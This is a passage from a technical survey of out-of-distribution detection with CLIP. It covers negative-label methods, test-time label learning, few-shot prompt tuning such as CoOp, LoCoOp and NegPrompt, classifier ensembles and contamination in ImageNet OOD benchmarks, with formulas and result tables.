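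The wolf passes easily because none of the four words resembles it. Adding "wolf" as a negative label would lower the wolf's score to 2%, but NegLabel may well leave that word out because it selects words far from "dog". This rule keeps photographs of dogs from being rejected, but it also lets wolves through.

### How many words, and which ones

The choice of words matters more than the grouping. With 10,000 selected words, grouping lowered the average FPR95 from 28.19% to 25.40%. With 10,000 random WordNet words, grouping made almost no difference (34.82% and 34.69%). The next table gives the FPR95 for different numbers of words, always with grouping.

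| Negative labels | Words far from the class names | Random WordNet words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 99.24% | 45.00% |
| 1,000 | 36.14% | 35.69% |
| 10,000 | 25.40% | 34.69% |
| 50,000 | 31.67% | 34.03% |

The 100 words farthest from the class names do not help detect OOD images. Jiang and colleagues explain that these words are also far from the OOD images, so almost no images match them. With 50,000 words, the list includes many that resemble real classes, and the error rises again.

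Even adding 1,000 random words beat MCM here, but adding related WordNet words hurt CLIP in the tests by Miller and colleagues. The OOD images probably explain the difference, since the four collections here mostly show things unlike ImageNet's classes.

Jiang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for using many words. Suppose each negative label matches an ID image with probability $p_1$ and an OOD image with a higher probability $p_2$, independently of the other labels. With $M$ labels, the number of matches has mean $Mp$ and variance $Mp(1-p)$ and roughly follows a bell curve. A detector that rejects images with too many matches then has

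$$\text{FPR95} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)} - \sqrt{M}\,(p_2 - p_1)}{\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. If $p_1$ is 5% and $p_2$ is 8%, the formula gives 59% for 100 labels, 1.5% for 1,000 and practically zero for 10,000.

The measured error falls much more slowly and then rises. Real words are not independent, since an image that matches "petal" will usually match "blossom" too. Each additional word also lies closer to the real classes. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge both limits. The model explains why a small difference in matching can add up over many words, but it can't predict how many words to use.

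### What NegLabel gains

NegLabel's FPR95 was 1.91% on iNaturalist, 20.53% on SUN, 35.59% on Places and 43.56% on Textures. Jiang and colleagues attribute the very low error on iNaturalist to plant words, which separate its plant images well from ImageNet, where a large share of the classes are animals and foods. Images in the scene collections, SUN and Places, often contain several things at once, some of which resemble ImageNet classes.

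NegLabel's advantage over MCM is larger when the listed classes appear in unusual styles. With drawings from ImageNet-Sketch as the ID images, the average FPR95 was 27.42% for NegLabel and 70.13% for MCM. With artworks from ImageNet-R, the figures were 20.63% and 76.72%. CLIP confuses the listed classes with one another more often on such images, which lowers MCM's score but has little effect on NegLabel's, because it sums over all of those classes.

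NegLabel's results depend on the prompt template. "The nice" did best among eight templates, with an FPR95 of 25.40%, while "A photo of a" gave 36.78%. Most of the extra error came from Textures, where "A photo of a" gave 72.11%. The templates were compared on the same four OOD collections as the main result, so 25.40% may be too optimistic for a new task.

### Subtypes and proper nouns

A word can be far from most class names and still closely match an image of a listed class. *NegRefine* (Ansari, Wang and Xiong, 2025) examines ImageNet images that CSP rejects by mistake. CSP extends NegLabel by also combining WordNet's adjectives with general nouns such as "item" and "creature". The last column below shows how much more weight the negative label gets in the softmax than the correct class name.

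| Photograph | Cosine with the class name | Best negative label | Cosine | Weight ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daisy | 0.319 | blue-eyed african daisy | 0.348 | 18 |
| Beach | 0.275 | Costa Rica | 0.315 | 55 |
| Bee on a flower | 0.302 | tickseed sunflower | 0.319 | 5.5 |
| Leaf-shaped necklace | 0.289 | pinnate-leaved item | 0.291 | 1.2 |

In the daisy example, a negative label names a subtype of a listed class. CLIP tends to give specific names higher cosines than general ones, so an image of a daisy can match "african daisy" better than "daisy". NegLabel's 5% rule probably makes this more likely, since "african daisy" may resemble only one or two of the 1,000 class names. Comparing each word with its nearest class name instead does not solve the problem. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, it raised the FPR95 slightly, to 26.81%.

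The beach photograph shows a problem with using proper nouns as negative labels. It was not taken in Costa Rica, but Ansari and colleagues suggest that CLIP's training data links the country with beaches. In the last two photographs, the negative label and the class name each correctly describe something in the image.

NegRefine uses a language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to remove each negative label that is a proper noun or a subcategory of any of the ten class names most similar to it. This removed 1,749 proper nouns, about a fifth of the list, and 307 subcategories. WordNet's own hierarchy can miss such subcategories. For example, it places "african daisy" beside "daisy" instead of below it.

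For images that match both kinds of label, NegRefine joins the names. It takes the five best class names and the five best negative labels and embeds all 25 combinations, such as "bee and tickseed sunflower". The bee photograph has a cosine of 0.344 with this text, higher than with either name alone. If $c_{ij}$ is the cosine with the joint text for class $i$ and negative label $j$, and $n_j$ the cosine with the negative label alone, the additional score is

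$$S_{\text{MM}} = \max_{i,j} \frac{\exp(100\,c_{ij})}{\exp(100\,c_{ij}) + \exp(100\,n_j)}$$

and the final score is $S + 2\,S_{\text{MM}}$. If the class really is in the picture, adding its name should improve the match a lot.

Ansari and colleagues report a threshold of 2.85 for this total and 0.91 for $S$ alone. Since $S_{\text{MM}}$ cannot exceed 1, an image still needs an $S$ of at least 0.85 to pass. Among the images that $S$ alone would reject, the new term can therefore admit only those with an $S$ between 0.85 and 0.91. It may do more by rejecting OOD images, because any image with an $S_{\text{MM}}$ below 0.925 fails even if $S$ is 1. In their OOD example, the joint text raised the cosine by only 0.016, which gives an $S_{\text{MM}}$ of 0.83.

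Ansari and colleagues tested the methods on iNaturalist, OpenImage-O, NINCO and Clean, a hand-checked sample of common OOD datasets. They dropped SUN, Places and Textures as test sets because many of those pictures show ImageNet classes, a problem covered in a later section. The table gives FPR95 with ImageNet as the label list.

| Method | iNaturalist | OpenImage-O | Clean | NINCO | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
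| MCM | 32.20% | 41.03% | 57.79% | 79.33% | 52.59% |
| CLIPN | 19.11% | 30.36% | 41.56% | 66.51% | 39.39% |
| NegLabel | 1.91% | 28.62% | 41.22% | 68.70% | 35.11% |
| CSP | 1.54% | 28.94% | 38.75% | 68.65% | 34.47% |
| NegRefine | 1.47% | 23.85% | 33.18% | 61.96% | 30.12% |

Filtering alone lowered CSP's average from 34.47% to 31.88%, and the joint texts alone lowered it to 31.70%, so their benefits overlap. NegLabel still beats MCM on the cleaner images, but CLIPN beats NegLabel on NINCO, and even NegRefine accepts 62% of NINCO images. On the ten-class list ImageNet-10, NegRefine did slightly worse than CSP. Ansari and colleagues explain that images from such short lists are already easy to separate from OOD images.

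### Negative labels made from the incoming images

A fixed word list can miss whatever a particular camera or website happens to supply. Several methods therefore build negative labels from the test images as they arrive. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *TINS*, start from 2,000 WordNet words and add embeddings that correspond to no word at all:

1. Score each image against the class names and the current negative labels. If the score is below 0.3, suspect that the image is OOD.
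2. For a suspect, take the template "a photo of" and follow it with a trainable vector in place of a word. Start from the existing negative label that best suits the image.
3. Adjust the vector in 30 gradient steps, so that the embedding of the whole text moves towards the image and away from the listed classes.
4. Discard the result if it is as close to any class as that class's own name is.
5. Store the rest in a bank of at most 2,000 embeddings, then score the image again.

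The loss in step 3 for a text embedding $t$ and an image embedding $v$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \cos(t, v) + \frac{0.3}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(1 + \cos(t, \mu_k)\bigr)$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average embedding of 16 labelled images of class $k$. TINS therefore needs 16,000 labelled images for ImageNet, and comparing it with NegLabel, which needs only names, is not quite fair.

When the bank is full, TINS keeps the embeddings farthest from the listed classes and moves the others to a buffer. When the buffer is full, TINS mixes the better half of it with the bank and draws a new bank at random from the mix, so that embeddings from early images don't occupy the bank forever.

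On the four collections from the previous section, TINS averaged an FPR95 of 6.72%, compared with 25.40% for NegLabel and 14.04% for InterNeg, an earlier method that also makes negative embeddings from test images. Much of this improvement depends on safeguards against ID images that look OOD. The table shows the results of adding these safeguards one at a time.

| Safeguards | FPR95 |
| --- | --- |
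| None | 44.32% |
| Scores averaged over groups | 24.00% |
| Groups filled in random order | 9.87% |
| Embeddings pushed away from the listed classes | 6.68% |
| Buffer for displaced embeddings | 6.72% |

Learning from the test images without safeguards does worse than using NegLabel's fixed list. An unusual photograph of a dog can fall below the threshold, and the embedding made from it then lowers the scores of other dog photographs. It also lowers the score of the same photograph in step 5, so an image wrongly flagged as unfamiliar tends to stay flagged. The averaging in TINS also divides each group's negative weight by the number of its embeddings, which keeps scores from falling just because the bank grows.

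The results depend on the order in which images arrive. The first three rows in the table below show averages over the four collections, with the negative labels learned separately for each. In the last row, the collections arrive one after another and TINS keeps what it has learned.

| Order of images | InterNeg | TINS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ID and OOD mixed at random | 14.04% | 6.72% |
| All ID images first | 4.08% | 3.55% |
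| All OOD images first | 9.11% | 5.57% |
| Four OOD collections in sequence | | 9.60% |

The error is probably low when the ID images come first because they are scored before the bank has learned much from OOD images. That order isn't guaranteed in any real system. The bottom row is closer to a system that runs for a long time, and there the buffer reduces the error, which was 14.11% without it. Textures was affected most, with an FPR95 of 10.09% when it came first and 22.84% when it came after the other three collections.

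The proportion of OOD images also matters. Yang and colleagues mixed 10,000 SUN images with different numbers of ImageNet images. TINS had an FPR95 of 2.47% with equal numbers and 3.48% with ten ID images for every OOD image. At fifty to one, its FPR95 rose to 12.22%, compared with 15.66% for InterNeg. For a system that rarely receives unfamiliar images, the FPR95 of TINS would probably be near 12%, because few OOD images are available for the bank and many ID images might enter it by mistake.

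The gradient steps make TINS more accurate but slower. With 40 steps per suspect, its FPR95 fell from 21.80% to 6.66%, while its speed on one graphics card dropped from 263 images per second to 105.

*CoEvo* is the name of a method that adapts both words and images and needs no labelled examples. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models*, keep four stores:

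- the embeddings of the class names, which never change
- the negative labels, which start as a NegLabel-style list and grow
- images that the method confidently accepted, sorted by class
- images that it confidently rejected, sorted by negative label

After confidently rejecting an image, CoEvo searches the dictionary for the words closest to it and adds them to the negative labels. After confidently accepting one, it adds the words farthest from the image. In both cases, it then adds the image to the matching store. If the store is full, the new image replaces the least certain one only if its own entropy is lower. CoEvo changes nothing when the score is close to the threshold. The final score is a weighted average of two NegLabel scores, one computed with the words and one with the stored images, and the word-based score gets at least half the weight.

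Tang and colleagues report that CoEvo improved AUROC on ImageNet by 1.33% and cut FPR95 by 45.98% compared with the best negative-label methods. The second figure must be a relative reduction, since NegLabel's FPR95 was only 25.40%. CoEvo also relies on its initial predictions, so if it confidently rejects a photograph of a husky, the dictionary search may add "sled dog" as a negative label and make it more likely to reject the next husky.

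### Does the dictionary give away the answers?

WordNet is large enough to contain the names of many OOD test classes. One can therefore object that NegLabel is closer to the method of Fort and colleagues, which is explicitly given those names, than to a method that knows only the listed classes.

Jiang and colleagues consider this fair if the vocabulary is large enough. They compare it with zero-shot classification, which researchers accept as a test even though CLIP's pre-training data may include the same classes. They add that developers who know what OOD images to expect can put labels for them on the list. For example, someone with a wildlife camera could add "person" and "car".

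The reply holds for everyday photographs. Anyone can download WordNet, and NegLabel selects its words without looking at the OOD images. The selected words are also much less useful than the true names, with an FPR95 of 25.40% compared with 14.69%.

But the gain over MCM depends heavily on the vocabulary. When Jiang and colleagues replaced WordNet with a sample of English Wikipedia titles, the FPR95 rose to 47.78%, worse than MCM. Yang and colleagues report 43.02% for NegLabel with a list called Common-20K, about the same as MCM. A third vocabulary of English words gave 30.59%, so WordNet isn't the only one that works. Still, a user whose unfamiliar images show things that have no dictionary name, such as a new kind of manufacturing defect, has little reason to expect the WordNet figure. Jiang and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with the names of the test classes removed from WordNet,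 so their results don't show how much those names contribute.

Methods that learn from incoming images depend less on the dictionary because they get information about the OOD classes from the test images. TINS had an FPR95 of 7.48% with Common-20K, close to its 6.72% with WordNet. A deployed system can also learn this way, as long as enough unfamiliar images arrive.

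## Learning prompts from a few labelled images

A dictionary works well only if it contains suitable words. A user with a few labelled images of the listed classes can train the prompts instead. In the usual version of this task, called few-shot detection, the training set has one to sixteen images per class and no OOD images.

### What CoOp trains

CoOp, which Kaiyang Zhou and colleagues published in 2022, trains 16 vectors in place of the template's words. Each vector has 512 entries, so training adjusts only 8,192 numbers. The loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CoOp}}$, is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the true label.

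With 16 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, CoOp raised CLIP-B/16's accuracy from 67.0% to 72.1%. In *LoCoOp*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) found that CoOp was worse than zero-shot MCM at OOD detection with one image per class, but better with 16. The average FPR95 on the four usual OOD collections was 42.82% for MCM, 44.81% for CoOp with one image per class and 36.83% for CoOp with 16.

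The loss falls whenever the true label's score rises relative to those of the other listed labels, whatever the cause. Miyai and colleagues argue that training therefore also pulls the class embeddings towards backgrounds. If most dogs in the training images stand on grass, training can lower the loss by making the "dog" embedding more similar to grass.

This does no harm when dogs are the only class on the list that appears on grass, but it can cause errors in out-of-distribution detection. Suppose a photograph of an empty meadow has cosines of 0.20 with "dog", 0.20 with "wolf" and 0.18 with "cat", which gives an MCM score of 0.3356. If training raises the cosine with "dog" to 0.23, the score rises to 0.3423, about the same as the score of the wolfish dog in the earlier example.

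Backgrounds may not fully explain the poor result with one image. CoOp's accuracy of 66.2% was also below zero-shot CLIP's in that case, so the prompt may have been trained on too little data.

### LoCoOp: background patches as OOD examples

LoCoOp adds a penalty for matching the background. It uses the 14 × 14 grid of patch features that GL-MCM also uses, and repeats these steps for each training image:

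1. Compare each of the 196 patches with all the class names and rank the names by probability.
2. Select the patches for which the image's true class is not among the top $K$ names. Miyai and colleagues use $K = 200$ for ImageNet.
3. Treat the selected patches as OOD features and compute the entropy of each one's probabilities over the class names.
4. Change the prompt vectors so that the whole image matches its true class better and the entropy of the selected patches rises.

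In a photograph of a husky on grass, a patch on the husky's head would probably rank "husky" near the top, while a patch of grass might rank it 600th and be selected. The selection changes during training because the prompt changes. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CoOp}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{OOD}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{OOD}} = -H(p_j)$$

where $p_j$ is the set of probabilities for a selected patch $j$, $H$ is the entropy and $\lambda = 0.25$. Miyai and colleagues describe the aim as making the patch dissimilar to every class. Strictly, a patch could also reach the highest entropy by being equally similar to every class, but that is enough to give it a low MCM score.

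The next table gives the averages over the four collections. The local score is the one from GL-MCM.

| Training | Score | FPR95, 1 image | AUROC, 1 image | FPR95, 16 images | AUROC, 16 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoOp | MCM | 44.81% | 90.03% | 36.83% | 91.93% |
| LoCoOp | MCM | 40.17% | 91.53% | 33.98% | 92.69% |
| CoOp | MCM + local | 36.58% | 90.25% | 30.67% | 91.82% |
| LoCoOp | MCM + local | 33.52% | 92.14% | 28.66% | 93.52% |

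LoCoOp beats CoOp in every column. Its advantage over zero-shot CLIP is smaller when both use the local score, since in the same experiments GL-MCM had an FPR95 of 35.47% without any training. On iNaturalist, GL-MCM was slightly better than LoCoOp with 16 images (15.18% against 16.05%). LoCoOp improved most over GL-MCM on textures, where FPR95 fell from 57.93% to 42.28%, and on the scene collection SUN, where it fell from 30.42% to 23.44%.

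$K$ matters little between the extremes. At $K = 0$ every patch counts as OOD, including those that show the dog, and detection gets worse. At $K = 1{,}000$ no patch counts as OOD, and LoCoOp becomes CoOp. Even at $K = 980$, which selects only about one patch per image, LoCoOp did much better than CoOp. A shorter label list needs a lower $K$. *Prompt Optimization Meets Subspace Representation Learning for Few-shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which selects patches the same way, sets $K$ to 100 for 1,000 classes and 20 for 100 classes.

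LoCoOp takes about 1.4 times as long to train as CoOp. It is slightly more accurate than CoOp with one training image per class (66.9% against 66.2%) but slightly less accurate with 16 (71.7% against 72.1%). Miyai and colleagues suspect that it does worse with 16 images because backgrounds are sometimes useful clues. For example, grass makes it more likely that an animal is a dog, and a prompt trained to ignore grass loses that evidence.

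### Learning what a class is not

LoCoOp trains on stand-ins for OOD images but gives the classifier no text for them to match. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) groups methods by whether they use stand-in images and whether they use extra texts. Methods that add only texts learn negative prompts, which are meant to match images that resemble a class but don't belong to it.

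Writing "not a photo of a dog" doesn't achieve this, because CLIP handles negation poorly. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Transferable Negative Prompts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, therefore train the words. Their method, NegPrompt, first trains an ordinary CoOp prompt and freezes it. It then trains two negative templates, each a string of vectors followed by the class name, which gives 2,000 negative embeddings for ImageNet. The loss has three parts:

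- For each training image, the probabilities over the negative embeddings alone should be even. A photograph of a dog should match the negative prompt for "dog" no better than the one for "cat".
- Each negative embedding should stay close to the ordinary embedding of its class. Otherwise it could drift to a place where it matches no image at all, like the 100 words farthest from the class names in NegLabel.
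- The negative embeddings of one class should differ from each other.

The detector uses the MCM formula with the negative embeddings added to the denominator. If $s_i$ are the cosines with the $K$ ordinary prompts and $n_{l,j}$ the cosine with negative template $l$ for class $j$, the score is

$$S = \max_i \frac{\exp(s_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(s_j/\tau) + \sum_{l}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(n_{l,j}/\tau)}$$

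With 16 images per class, NegPrompt had an average FPR95 of 23.01% and an AUROC of 94.81%, and it kept CoOp's accuracy of 72.1%. Training the ordinary and negative prompts together did much worse, with an FPR95 of 90.07%, because the ordinary prompts were no longer a fixed reference.

Two details weaken the comparison with other methods. Li and colleagues copied LoCoOp's 28.66% from its paper, which used OpenAI's weights. They describe their own CLIP as coming from OpenCLIP, so the encoders may differ. They also report an average FPR95 of 51.68% for CoOp, but the four values beside it average 38.94%. The improvement over CoOp is therefore about 16 points, not the 28 they state.

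LSN, a related method by Jun Nie and colleagues, learns separate negative prompts for each class. Miyai and colleagues note in their survey that NegPrompt's templates are shared by all classes, so they can be applied to class names not in the training set.

### Outliers cropped from the training images

Bai, Han and colleagues (2023), in *ID-like Prompt Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add both stand-in images and stand-in texts. They cut 256 random crops from each training image and compare them with the text "a photo of a" plus the class name. They treat the 32 most similar crops as ID and the 32 least similar as outliers, such as a crop showing a tail and a lot of lawn. These outliers partly resemble the class, as many near-OOD images do.

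The method trains one prompt per class and 100 extra prompts that contain no class name. Training encourages ID crops to match their class's prompt and outliers to match the extra prompts, and another loss term keeps the extra prompts from becoming alike. The detector sums the softmax weights of the class prompts, as NegLabel does, and rejects images with a low sum.

Much of the gain comes from that sum. With one image per class, the trained class prompts alone had an FPR95 of 49.57% under MCM. Including the extra prompts lowered it to 44.18%, and then replacing the maximum with the sum lowered it to 27.69%. The choice of outliers also affects FPR95. In a separate comparison, it was 61.83% with outliers from a set of bird photographs, 57.15% with random noise, and 24.94% with crops from one training image per class.

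Bai and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 26.08% for ID-like prompts with four images per class, compared with 38.24% for LoCoOp. Their average leaves out SUN, which they tested separately. ID-like prompts did worse than LoCoOp there (42.03% against 33.06%), which they attribute to SUN images that actually show ImageNet classes, a fault the next section covers. But LoCoOp was tested on the same images, so the fault can explain only part of the gap. With SUN included, ID-like prompts average 30.07%. LoCoOp's 38.24% was also measured without the local score. With that score, LoCoOp averaged 29.61% on all four collections, so the two methods have about the same FPR95.

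### Separate prompts for parts of an image

LoCoOp and GL-MCM compare the same class embedding with both the whole image and each patch. This may be a poor fit, because a text that describes a whole tiger may not describe its ear. *Local-Prompt* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) keeps "a photo of a" for the whole image and trains a second set of prompts for patches only.

The method selects ID and outlier crops in much the same way as Bai and colleagues. Its loss compares the patches of each crop with one local prompt per class and a few local negative prompts, counting only the $k$ best-matching patches for each prompt. Patches from an ID crop should match their class's local prompt, and patches from an outlier crop should match the negative ones. At test time, the method adds the average of the $k$ best patch probabilities to MCM, whereas GL-MCM adds only the single best, so an accidental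 match in one patch has less influence.

Zeng and colleagues give the example of a cat and a tiger, which look alike overall and differ mainly on the forehead. With four images per class, they report an FPR95 5.17 points lower than that of the best earlier method. The prompt for the whole image stays untrained, so a user can replace it with one from CoOp or LoCoOp after training.

### Results on the same test

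The table shows results for CLIP-B/16 with ImageNet as the label list, averaged over all four OOD collections. The LoCoOp rows include the local score. The averages for ID-like prompts combine the main results of Bai and colleagues with their separate SUN figures. The figures given with a standard deviation come from *Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which repeated each few-shot experiment several times. SCT is the method from *Self-Calibrated Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024).

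| Method | Images per class | FPR95 | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LoCoOp | 1 | 33.52% | 92.14% |
| Local-Prompt | 1 | 34.05% ± 2.75 | 92.69% ± 0.41 |
| ID-like prompts | 1 | 31.78% | 93.49% |
| LoCoOp | 4 | 29.61% | 93.01% |
| SCT | 4 | 28.14% ± 0.42 | 93.04% ± 0.19 |
| ID-like prompts | 4 | 30.07% | 93.68% |
| LoCoOp | 16 | 28.66% | 93.52% |
| NegPrompt | 16 | 23.01% | 94.81% |

With one or four images per class, the methods' FPR95 values are within about two points of each other, and the differences at one image are smaller than Local-Prompt's standard deviation. At 16 images, NegPrompt is clearly ahead, subject to the doubt about its encoder. The method by Tamang and colleagues, which compares adapted and frozen embeddings, had an even lower FPR95 of 18.53%.

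*GP-Adapter* (2026) fits a Gaussian process without gradient training. This statistical model predicts from similarity to known examples and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Alone, GP-Adapter was competitive with CoOp and LoCoOp. Combined with LoCoOp, it had the lowest average FPR95 and the highest average AUROC of the methods compared. This suggests that uncertainty estimates and trained prompts help detect partly different out-of-distribution images.

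### Combining three classifiers

A user with a full training set has another option. Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025), in *COOkeD*, average the class probabilities of three classifiers:

- a conventional network trained on the labelled images
- a probe, which is a single linear layer trained on CLIP's frozen image features
- zero-shot CLIP with the template "a photo of a"

The OOD score is the entropy of the averaged probabilities. Averaging helps because the three classifiers tend to make different mistakes. Wrong training labels don't affect zero-shot CLIP, which doesn't use them, while the conventional network can learn to classify kinds of image that CLIP handles badly.

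Suppose three classifiers, each with the labels "dog", "wolf" and "cat", see an animal that is none of these. One gives 90% to "dog", another 90% to "wolf" and the third 90% to "cat", with 5% for each remaining label. Each classifier looks confident, with an entropy of 0.39. Their average gives every label a third, which raises the entropy to 1.10, the maximum for three labels. If all three had agreed on "dog", the entropy of the average would have been 0.39. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also tried averaging the three top confidences, which ignores such disagreement, and this consistently gave the worst detection.

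In the table below, the conventional network is a small ResNet-18, the other two use CLIP-B/16, and the score is the highest averaged probability. The near-OOD images are NINCO for ImageNet and unlisted textures for the texture task.

| Task | Measure | Conventional | Probe | Zero-shot CLIP | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | Accuracy | 69.2% | 74.6% | 67.0% | 77.3% |
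| ImageNet | AUROC, NINCO | 77.7% | 76.9% | 75.1% | 82.2% |
| ImageNet | AUROC, iNaturalist | 87.1% | 89.1% | 88.5% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-100, about 40% of training labels wrong | Accuracy | 62.2% | 71.2% | 66.5% | 74.6% |
| Textures | Accuracy | 79.5% | 83.7% | 55.8% | 84.6% |
| Textures | AUROC, unlisted textures | 71.5% | 80.7% | 59.6% | 77.7% |

On ImageNet, COOkeD beats the best of the models it combines by about four points or more in AUROC. On textures, zero-shot CLIP is so weak that including it with equal weight makes detection worse than the probe alone. SCALE, a score for conventional classifiers, detected OOD images better on ImageNet using only a ResNet-50. Its AUROC was 81.4% on near-OOD and 96.5% on far-OOD images, against 76.3% and 93.5% for COOkeD with a ResNet-50 and CLIP-B/16. COOkeD was more accurate on the listed classes, with 79.8% against 76.2%.

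COOkeD runs every test image through two image encoders. According to the paper, it takes little compute compared with training several full networks, since only one network and one linear layer need training. A user who already has a conventional classifier can add zero-shot CLIP with no further training, and on ImageNet this pair detected OOD images about as well as all three classifiers together.

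### What is lost against zero-shot use

Few-shot methods need labelled images of every class, which means 1,000 to 16,000 images for ImageNet. On the four usual collections, LoCoOp with 16,000 images had a higher FPR95 than NegLabel, which reached 25.40% with class names and a dictionary. Labelled images are therefore most useful where no dictionary covers the likely OOD images. LAPT, described in the survey by Miyai and colleagues, avoids the labelling by using class names to retrieve or generate training images.

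Trained prompts also depend on the label list used in training. Li and colleagues tested this by training prompts on images from only 100 ImageNet classes, then using them with all 1,000 class names. The table gives the average FPR95, with CoOp's first value computed from its four separate results.

| Method | Trained on 1,000 classes | Trained on 100 classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CoOp | 38.94% | 45.28% |
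| LoCoOp | 28.66% | 37.09% |
| NegPrompt | 23.01% | 25.86% |

CoOp trained on 100 classes was worse than MCM, which had 42.74% without any training. NegPrompt lost less than three points, probably because all classes share its negative templates. A user who adds classes after training should therefore compare the learned prompts with "a photo of a", especially since CoOp's confidence on new classes is also badly calibrated.

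Results also depend on which images are in the training sample. In repeated experiments with one image per class, the standard deviation of Local-Prompt's FPR95 was 4.9 points on both iNaturalist and textures. For SCT with four images per class, it was 2.6 points on iNaturalist and 1.3 on textures. The methods also differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sample size, but a single photograph can easily be untypical of its class. With so few images, it makes sense to train on several samples and to set the threshold on images that were not used for training.

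## Unfamiliar classes that resemble known ones, and faults in the benchmarks

Most detection results so far come from one test, which uses ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the label list and takes OOD images from iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. Detectors make far more errors when the unlisted classes resemble listed ones. The usual test also has faults that can make a good detector look worse than a bad one.

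### Why a similar class scores high

ImageNet's class list includes "sea lion" but no fur seal. The two animals look alike, and many people who caption photographs of fur seals probably call them sea lions. CLIP learns which words accompany which pictures, so "a photo of a sea lion" also has a high cosine similarity with a picture of a fur seal. A score that measures how well the best listed name describes the image will therefore be high for a fur seal.

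Moving the threshold doesn't solve this. Suppose 5% of dog photographs have a cosine below 0.23 with "dog", and the wolf photograph from the earlier example has 0.24. A threshold of 0.23 accepts the wolf. Raising it to 0.25 rejects the wolf, but also rejects the dog photographs between 0.23 and 0.25, which might be a fifth of all dog photographs. CLIP's image embedding does separate the two animals, since the wolf photograph has a cosine of 0.28 with "wolf", but the detector doesn't compare the image with a text that would reveal the difference.

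The problem gets worse as the list of known classes grows. MCM did well when Ming and colleagues tested it with ten known ImageNet classes and twenty similar unfamiliar ones, but with 1,000 known classes, many more unfamiliar things closely resemble one of them.

### CLIP's advantage at different levels of difficulty

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, measured how detection changes as the unlisted classes get harder. They built a separate test for each of 525 ImageNet classifiers:

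1. Take the classes of ImageNet-21k, the larger collection that contains ImageNet's 1,000. Remove the listed classes, broader or narrower versions of them ("bear" when the list has "brown bear"), and objects that usually appear together with them, such as a pool table with a pool ball.
2. For each remaining class, average the classifier's confidence over 150 images.
3. Sort the classes by this average and form groups of 1,000 neighbouring classes.
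4. Pick eleven groups at equal steps from the lowest average to the highest. These are severity levels 0 to 10.
5. Measure the AUROC at each level on 50 further images per class.

Most unlisted classes appeared at every difficulty level, depending on the classifier. A few were hard for nearly all classifiers, such as the viceroy, a butterfly that looks almost exactly like the listed monarch. Every classifier labelled more than half of the viceroy photographs "monarch".

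Galil and colleagues ran the same procedure on several versions of CLIP, using the highest cosine as the score. The best version, a large ResNet, had a higher average AUROC over the eleven levels than 96% of the other models, though it wasn't trained on ImageNet. But its lead shrank as the severity rose, and at level 10 it was below the median. They also compared three ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways. The CLIP version was ahead up to level 6 and behind after that.

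The models were tested on different images, but they can still be compared at level 10. No group of classes is harder for a classifier than its own hardest group, so a classifier that does better on its hardest classes than CLIP does on CLIP's must also beat CLIP on CLIP's hardest classes. More than half of the classifiers therefore beat this CLIP model on the classes that are hardest for it.

Galil and colleagues suspect that the class names cause the drop. "Monarch butterfly" and "viceroy butterfly" share a word, so CLIP may match any butterfly to the monarch's label, even one that looks quite different. A conventional classifier doesn't use the names, so it confuses only butterflies that look alike. Galil and colleagues did not test this idea. One test would be to replace the common names with scientific ones, although CLIP probably learned those less well.

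Galil and colleagues also found that the highest cosine separated listed from unlisted classes well but was poor at separating CLIP's correct predictions from its mistakes. Softmax confidence was good at spotting mistakes but mediocre at OOD detection. This seems to conflict with the test by Miller and colleagues, in which softmax beat the cosine at spotting images whose label was missing. The results may differ because Miller and colleagues counted only the listed images that CLIP had classified correctly, whereas Galil and colleagues counted all of them, including dogs that CLIP had assigned to the wrong breed. Such a dog gets a low softmax confidence because two breeds share the probability, but its highest cosine can still be high.

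The results at the hardest levels need some caution, because the images in this benchmark are not all of unlisted classes.

### ImageNet objects in the OOD images

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, looked through 400 random images from each of the common OOD datasets for ImageNet. They counted an image as contaminated if any object from the 1,000 ImageNet classes was visible, even in the background, and ignored unclear cases. Some contamination follows from the class names, since Places has a category "hayfield" and "hay" is an ImageNet class. Other cases are accidental, such as an aeroplane in a picture of the sky or a zebra among the "striped" textures.

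The table combines their counts with later measurements from *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026). The last two columns give the lowest FPR95 that any of 21 detectors reached on EVA02-L, a strong conventional ImageNet classifier, with and without the contaminated images.

| OOD dataset | Images with ImageNet objects | FPR95, full dataset | FPR95, cleaned sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
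| iNaturalist (plants) | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| Benchmark by Galil and colleagues | 38.2% | 13.8% | 9.0% |

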